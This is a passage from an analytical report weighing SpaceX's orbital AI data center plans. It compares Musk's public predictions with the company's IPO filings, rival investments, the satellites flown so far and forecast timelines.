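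The case for having regulators judge feasibility is weaker. If an orbital data center fails commercially, its owners and investors lose their money, and regulators are not obviously better than them at predicting the price of a Starship launch. Regulators do need to know whether failed satellites would endanger others, but they can require reliable disposal without deciding whether the business makes sense.

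Brookings also worried about competition, because Amazon's satellite business and OneWeb, two of Starlink's main rivals, depend on SpaceX for launches. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its conclusions. The concern is reasonable whoever pays for the research, because SpaceX would control the rockets, most of the satellites and the laser network that other data centers might need.

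The license schedule leaves time to set up a task force, since SpaceX has until November 2035 to put 100,000 satellites in orbit. Regulators could use the first few thousand to measure exhaust, metal particles and brightness, and could require SpaceX to disclose its materials now. Waiting for the later deadlines would be riskier, because by then SpaceX would have factories and customers that depended on launching hundreds of thousands of satellites a year.

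## Promises to investors and hardware flown so far

SpaceX raised $75 billion from investors in June 2026, and its promises to them included orbital data centers. It had not flown one by early December. A fair test of the charge of hype is to compare Musk's public statements with SpaceX's legal filings and with the satellites that have reached orbit.

### What Musk predicted

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk called orbital data centers a "no-brainer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. He also predicted there that space would soon be the cheapest place to run AI. Later statements from him and SpaceX are mostly about when the satellites will fly. Newsweek reported the last two statements in the table.

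| Date | Who | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Musk, at Davos | Space is the cheapest place for AI within two or three years | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, in its share-sale filing | Deployment of AI satellites begins "as early as 2028" | None |
| July 2026 | Musk, on *The Sean Hannity Show* | First AI satellite within a year, large-scale deployment by 2028 | July 2027, then 2028 |
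| Reported November 2026 | Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief | First orbital computing satellite in 2027 | End of 2027 |

None of these deadlines has passed. The launch dates are also compatible, since SpaceX could fly prototypes in 2027 and begin regular deployment in 2028.

The Davos prediction is much harder to meet, because a working satellite can still be an expensive place to run AI. In Forethought's model, building and launching the satellites must cost no more than about $250 per kilogram for orbit to match a grid-connected site. In 2026 the cost was around $3,000 per kilogram, split roughly evenly between launch and construction. It would have to fall by more than 90 percent by January 2029.

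"Large-scale" is vague, but Starship's capacity sets a rough ceiling for 2028. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes, and its permit in Texas allows 25 flights a year. If all 25 carried AI satellites, they would add 100 to 175 MW of computing power a year. The range depends on whether an AI1 weighs what SpaceX told the FCC or what its published ratio implies. With 100 flights a year, the first increase SpaceX has requested, they would add 400 to 700 MW. SpaceX's Colossus sites on the ground already have about 1,000 MW.

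### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX warned in a draft filing that its plans for orbital computing involved "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters first reported the warning in April, and The Star reprinted the article as *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Futurism presented the warning as an admission in Tangermann's *SpaceX Admits AI Data Centers in Space May Be a Really Terrible Idea*.

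The warning is weaker evidence than that headline suggests. US securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the risks, and a thorough list protects it from lawsuits if things go badly. SpaceX therefore had good reason to include the warning even if its engineers were confident. The sentence containing the warning also covers industry on the Moon and between the planets, which is much further off.

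SpaceX was more specific in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, where it wrote that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." It could deploy early ones without full reuse, but more slowly and at higher cost. This agrees with the independent cost studies. SpaceX has not yet flown any Starship upper stage twice.

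SpaceX also described its goal of launching 100 GW of computing power a year, but warned that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". It said it believed orbital data centers could "eventually" become cheaper than those on the ground, but gave no date. At Davos, Musk had given a deadline of two or three years. The best evidence for the charge of hype is the difference between what he told that audience and what his company wrote in a document that investors could sue over.

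Other parts of the filing are as promotional as Musk's remarks on stage. A list of SpaceX's "achievements and historic milestones" includes being "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale", although nobody has built any at scale. SpaceX also claimed that its work on Starlink had already solved the hardest part of developing the satellites. That is plausible for steering, laser links and mass production, but less so for cooling.

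The filing's launch mass figures are also optimistic. SpaceX calculated that 100 GW a year would require launching about a million tonnes annually, assuming satellites with more than 100 kW of computing power per tonne. That is 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025. A week later it presented AI1, whose published ratio of 70 kW per ton raises the requirement to 1.4 million tonnes. If each satellite weighs 3 tonnes, as SpaceX told the FCC, the requirement would be 2.5 million tonnes.

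### The part orbital computing played in the share sale

SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at an expected price of $135, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). It raised $75 billion and was worth about $2.2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on June 12, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX's Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). That was almost 120 times its 2025 revenue, and it made an operating loss of $2.6 billion that year. Investors were clearly paying for businesses that did not exist yet or were still small.

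The timing of the AI1 video supports the critics. Musk presented the satellite on June 8, four days before trading began. PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) called this unusual for a company in its quiet period, the weeks around a share sale when companies normally limit publicity. Small investors in seven European countries could still order shares, since SpaceX expected to close that part of the offering around June 11.

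It is impossible to say how much of the $2.2 trillion depended on orbital data centers. Ars Technica judged that SpaceX had pinned most of its future value on them, which goes further than the filing does. SpaceX estimated its potential markets at $28.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion was AI software for businesses. AI infrastructure, on the ground and in orbit together, accounted for $2.4 trillion, or 8 percent. But SpaceX also argued that cheap computing from orbit would help it sell the software, so an investor who doubted the satellites had reason to doubt some of the software estimate too.

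SpaceX's existing computing business is on the ground. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus sites, including about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is $15 billion a year, or 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX would need about 4,500 AI1 satellites to supply as many GPUs from orbit.

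### Musk's companies as each other's customers

Genkina explained the plan by saying that one of Musk's companies would pay another to launch the hardware. This was partly out of date by July, when IEEE Spectrum published its article, because SpaceX had owned xAI since February and payments within a company cancel out in its accounts. SpaceX bears the cost of launching its own data centers and earns nothing from them until an outside customer pays for the computing.

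A version of the criticism still applies after the merger. Investors who see thousands of planned Starship flights may forget that SpaceX is both the seller and the buyer of those flights. Tesla is still a separate company, so its chip-making venture with SpaceX could also move money from one group of Musk's shareholders to another. As of June, the two companies had agreed only on a general framework, without budgets or dates.

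Starlink began the same way. SpaceX built a rocket that could fly more often than its customers needed, then filled the spare flights with its own satellites. Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026, and SpaceX's connectivity business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The fact that SpaceX is its own best customer is therefore weak evidence of a sham. Starlink became a real business because millions of outsiders paid for it, and orbital computing has no comparable customer base so far.

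Altman made a similar accusation in July, with a brief jibe about selling "short-term space datacenters". OpenAI's models compete with Grok for customers and computing power, and Altman had once considered a similar venture. The remark provides no evidence about radiators or launch costs. The most reasonable part of it is "short-term", since many specialists who expect orbital data centers to work also think Musk's dates are too early.

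### What rivals and their investors have spent

Supporters can reply that others besides Musk have put money into the idea, including some with no reason to help him. Starcloud raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion. In August it raised another $250 million at $2.3 billion, from investors that included Nvidia and Cisco. Google has paid for its own satellite. In addition to its data-relay network, Blue Origin has applied to the FCC for more than 50,000 satellites that would do computing in orbit, though it has announced no timeline.

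Ariel Ekblaw, who heads the Aurelia Institute, a space research organization, told Newsweek that she considers the obstacles surmountable and thinks the amount of capital Musk and Bezos intend to invest will help overcome them.

The spending shows that belief in orbital data centers extends well beyond Musk, but it is much weaker evidence that they will succeed. A venture investor can pay a high price for a small chance of success. If a successful Starcloud would be worth $50 billion, a 5 percent chance of success would justify a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nvidia, which also sells Starcloud its chips, put $25 million into the August round, very little for a company its size, and an FCC application costs even less.

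The amounts are also small compared with the cost of the hardware. Starcloud has raised about $450 million. At today's launch cost, Forethought's model puts the cost at about $124 million per megawatt, so that money would buy less than 4 MW in orbit. That is enough to test the technology and prepare for cheaper rockets, which seems to be what the investors are paying for.

### What has flown

| Mission | Launch | Computing hardware | Work done | Main limit |
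|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body Computing Constellation, China | May 2025 | 12 satellites, together equal to two or three H100s | Ran the language model Qwen3 | Low computing power |
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | One H100, rated at 700 W | Ran Google's Gemma and trained a very small model | Radiator too weak for full power |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | October 1, 2026 | Four TPUs, with up to 1 kW for the whole satellite | Ran Gemma 4 | One chip at a time, for about 20 minutes |
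| SpaceX's AI1 | None yet, planned for 2027 | 120 kW on average | None | Not flown |

The Chinese satellites can reportedly perform about 5 quadrillion simple operations a second in total, while one H100 can do about 2 quadrillion, though the comparison is approximate. That capacity suits their main purpose, processing data that satellites collect, but is tiny by data center standards.

Starcloud-1 did the most ambitious work. In December 2025 it trained a model called nanoGPT on the complete works of Shakespeare, as described in 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. This was real training, but on a very small scale. Those works contain a little over a million tokens, and developers train leading models on more than ten million times as much text.

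Google's satellite launched on schedule. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, confirmed that it went up on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight that carries many customers' satellites. Google built it with the satellite company Planet. It is about the size of a refrigerator and has the computing power of a single server, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Google Gearing Up to Launch Experimental "Data Center" Into Space Next Week*.

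After about three weeks of checks, Google's engineers sent the satellite a prompt asking for a haiku from the point of view of a chip orbiting the Earth. The answer came back while the satellite was over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. Google announced the result on October 30 in Beals's *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), calling it the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. The claim is accurate but limited to TPUs, since Starcloud had run one of Google's models on an Nvidia chip in orbit ten months earlier.

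The satellite was working normally at the end of October, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). A chip can run for only 20 minutes, a limit that Stanciuc attributes to the power supply and 新智元 to the difficulty of getting rid of heat. A bigger solar array would fix the power problem and a bigger radiator would fix the heat problem, but either would add weight. Even if Google used a chip on every orbit, the chip would be working only about a fifth of the time. A commercial satellite has to compute almost continuously to pay for itself.

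Google will next test how heat and radiation affect the chips. If the chips perform well, it plans to launch two satellites in 2027 with more power and a laser link between them. This would be the first test in orbit of the fast, short-range links that Google's proposed clusters depend on. Google has kept to its original timetable so far.

So far, SpaceX's contribution to orbital computing has been launching other organizations' satellites, including Google's. Starcloud-1 and the Google prototype together have at most 1.7 kW for their chips. The first AI1 would have about 70 times as much, so one successful satellite in 2027 would be a bigger step than everything flown before it. It would test the cooling and the claimed weight, but it could not show whether SpaceX can build such satellites cheaply.

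### When large systems might arrive

Forecasts range from 2028 to the 2040s, partly because people are predicting different events.

Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates technology and spending for Congress, gave one of the few estimates from someone with no commercial stake. She told Newsweek that small computers on single satellites are already available. She expects orbital data centers big enough to replace large ones on the ground in the mid-2030s, after engineers overcome "significant engineering hurdles".

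In November, Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, called it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centers would be practical or economically feasible in the next decade or two, citing infrequent, expensive launches. His company sells computing from data centers on the ground, so he has a reason to doubt a competitor. But Amazon's founder owns Blue Origin, and the two companies evidently haven't agreed on a position.

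| Source | What it expects | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| SpaceX | First deployments of AI satellites | 2028 at the earliest |
| Forethought | Starship is cheap and frequent enough | 2029 to 2031 |
| Google's Suncatcher researchers | Launch costs fall to about $200 per kg | Mid-2030s |
| Deutsche Bank | Orbital costs approach those on the ground | Well into the 2030s |
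| Howard | Orbit can replace large ground data centers | Mid-2030s |
| Garman | Orbital data centers are economically feasible | Unlikely before 2036 to 2046 |

Most of the disagreement is about rockets. Garman's objection would largely disappear if Starship flew cheaply every day, which Forethought thinks could happen around 2030. Google's researchers assumed that launch costs would keep falling at about their historical rate as the industry launched more mass, which would delay cheap daily flights by several years. Starship could cut costs faster than that, since full reuse would be a sudden change in how rockets work.

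The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, an international climate technology conference, expects orbital data centers within a few years rather than decades. It also estimates that keeping enough satellites in orbit to meet 10 percent of projected AI demand in 2030 would take at least 700 launches of Starship-sized rockets a year, about 50 percent more than the 456 SpaceX has asked to make from Texas. Even if the technology works in 2028, it could still be far from a large share of the market in 2030.

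SpaceX's past forecasts help in judging its current dates. In September 2019, Musk said the company would try to put Starship in orbit within six months, and it took seven years. SpaceX projections leaked in 2017 showed Starlink with more than 40 million subscribers and $30 billion in revenue by 2025. Starlink ended that year with 8.9 million subscribers, and the connectivity business had revenue of $11.4 billion. Both projects succeeded despite missing these targets.

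SpaceX's short-range forecasts have been better. In June 2026, it expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and Starship did. A first AI1 in 2027 is therefore believable, and a few hundred megawatts by the end of the decade is possible if Starship's upper stage proves easy to reuse. Orbital data centers are very unlikely to be cheaper than those on the ground by January 2029, because SpaceX would need rapid reuse, far cheaper satellites and a large supply of chips within about two years. The mid-2030s is a better guess for orbital data centers that compete with large ones on Earth, though that also depends on Starship.
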